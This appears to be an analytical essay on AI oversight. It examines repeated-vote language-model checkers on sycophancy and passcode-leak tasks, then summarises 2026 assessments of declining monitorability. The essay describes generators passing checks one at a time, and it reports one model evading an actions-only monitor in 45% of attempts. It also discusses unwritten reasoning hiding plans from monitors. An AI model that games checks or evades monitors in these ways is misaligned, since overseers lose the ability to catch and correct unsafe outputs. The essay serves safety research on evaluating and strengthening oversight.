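Even independent checks are much easier to pass if the generator can work on them one at a time. Suppose each of two checks passes 1 in 100 outputs. Passing both at once takes about 10,000 tries, but a generator that can keep the part of its work that satisfied the first check and change only what the second examines needs about 200, or 100 for each check. An overseer can prevent this by requiring every revised output to pass all the checks again and reporting only a single verdict for the whole set.

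Watts and Sokol tried to reach very low failure rates with repeated votes from the same language model. In their procedure, n copies of a checker judge each draft. If at least k approve, the system returns the draft, and otherwise the generator writes a new one. When votes are independent, the chance that a draft passes is the binomial probability of at least k approvals. If one check costs r times as much as a draft, the average cost of an accepted output, measured in unchecked drafts, is

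(1 + n·r) / (share of drafts accepted).

The tests used two tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini had to give the right answer to a math problem after a scripted user insisted on a wrong one. In the other, a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 had to keep a passcode secret.

| | Math problem | Passcode |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Good drafts approved by a single check | 72.9% | 95.3% |
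| Bad drafts approved by a single check | 20.6% | 18.4% |
| Cost of a check, relative to a draft | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Estimated cost of a one-in-a-trillion failure rate (optimistic) | 50 drafts | 41 drafts |
| The same (conservative) | 109 drafts | 160 drafts |
| Failure rate measured with six checks per draft | 15.6% | 3.2% |

A failure here is a bad output that gets accepted. The optimistic estimate assumes every bad draft is equally likely to fool a check, while the conservative one uses a separate approval rate for each draft in the sample. On the conservative estimate, each tenfold reduction in failures takes another 10 to 13 unchecked drafts. That could be reasonable for an important decision, but few people would pay 100 times as much for ordinary chat.

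The measured failure rates are close to what the two estimates predicted. Watts and Sokol describe the threshold as four approvals out of six, but their formula matches the optimistic predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% only with a threshold of three. With four, it gives 3.7% and 0.4%, so the tests probably used three.

The passcode test also shows that these votes were not independent. The system accepted 1,000 of 1,137 drafts, including 32 unsafe ones. Only one of the 137 rejections was a mistake, so there were 168 bad drafts, and the six checkers let 19% of them through. Independent votes with a threshold of three would have let through about 8%. The panel accepted almost every good draft but seems to have been no better than a single check at stopping bad ones. A generator that wrote only bad drafts like these would need about five attempts to get one accepted.

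The one-in-a-trillion figures are extrapolated from a few bad drafts, 62 on one task and 11 on the other. Watts and Sokol prove that failures fall exponentially with cost if some safe output has a higher approval rate than any unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous. If one type of leak made up a fifth of all leaks, a sample of 11 bad drafts would still miss it 9% of the time. If checkers approved that type more often than any safe answer, a strict enough panel would select for it.

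### Two assessments from late 2026

Watts and Sokol used old models, but it is also uncertain whether a checker's error rate will last with newer ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

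According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out its reasoning, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. The article also reports that in a simulated test with weak protections, one recent model evaded an actions-only monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

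Unwritten reasoning could let a model reject poor plans before a monitor sees them. METR's researcher would have been caught through notes and brainstorming, and a model that needs fewer notes leaves less evidence. These results don't show that models already search for evasions this way in normal use. AISI also found that models told to leave something out of their written reasoning struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words, and it still considers monitoring useful.

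In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. They studied how well models reason without writing and how well models control what they write, which they call imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and they doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. The October review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's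 internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on its models' limited ability. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one of the limitations it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

The two assessments are compatible, because METR judged the risk from particular models while AISI measured a trend across models. Together they suggest that the difficulty of evasion is a weak basis for trusting future systems. If risk is low mainly because current models can't evade oversight well, a more capable model needs a new assessment even if the monitor and its measured error rate stay the same. METR's November companion, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that a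 new assessment can become necessary soon. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.
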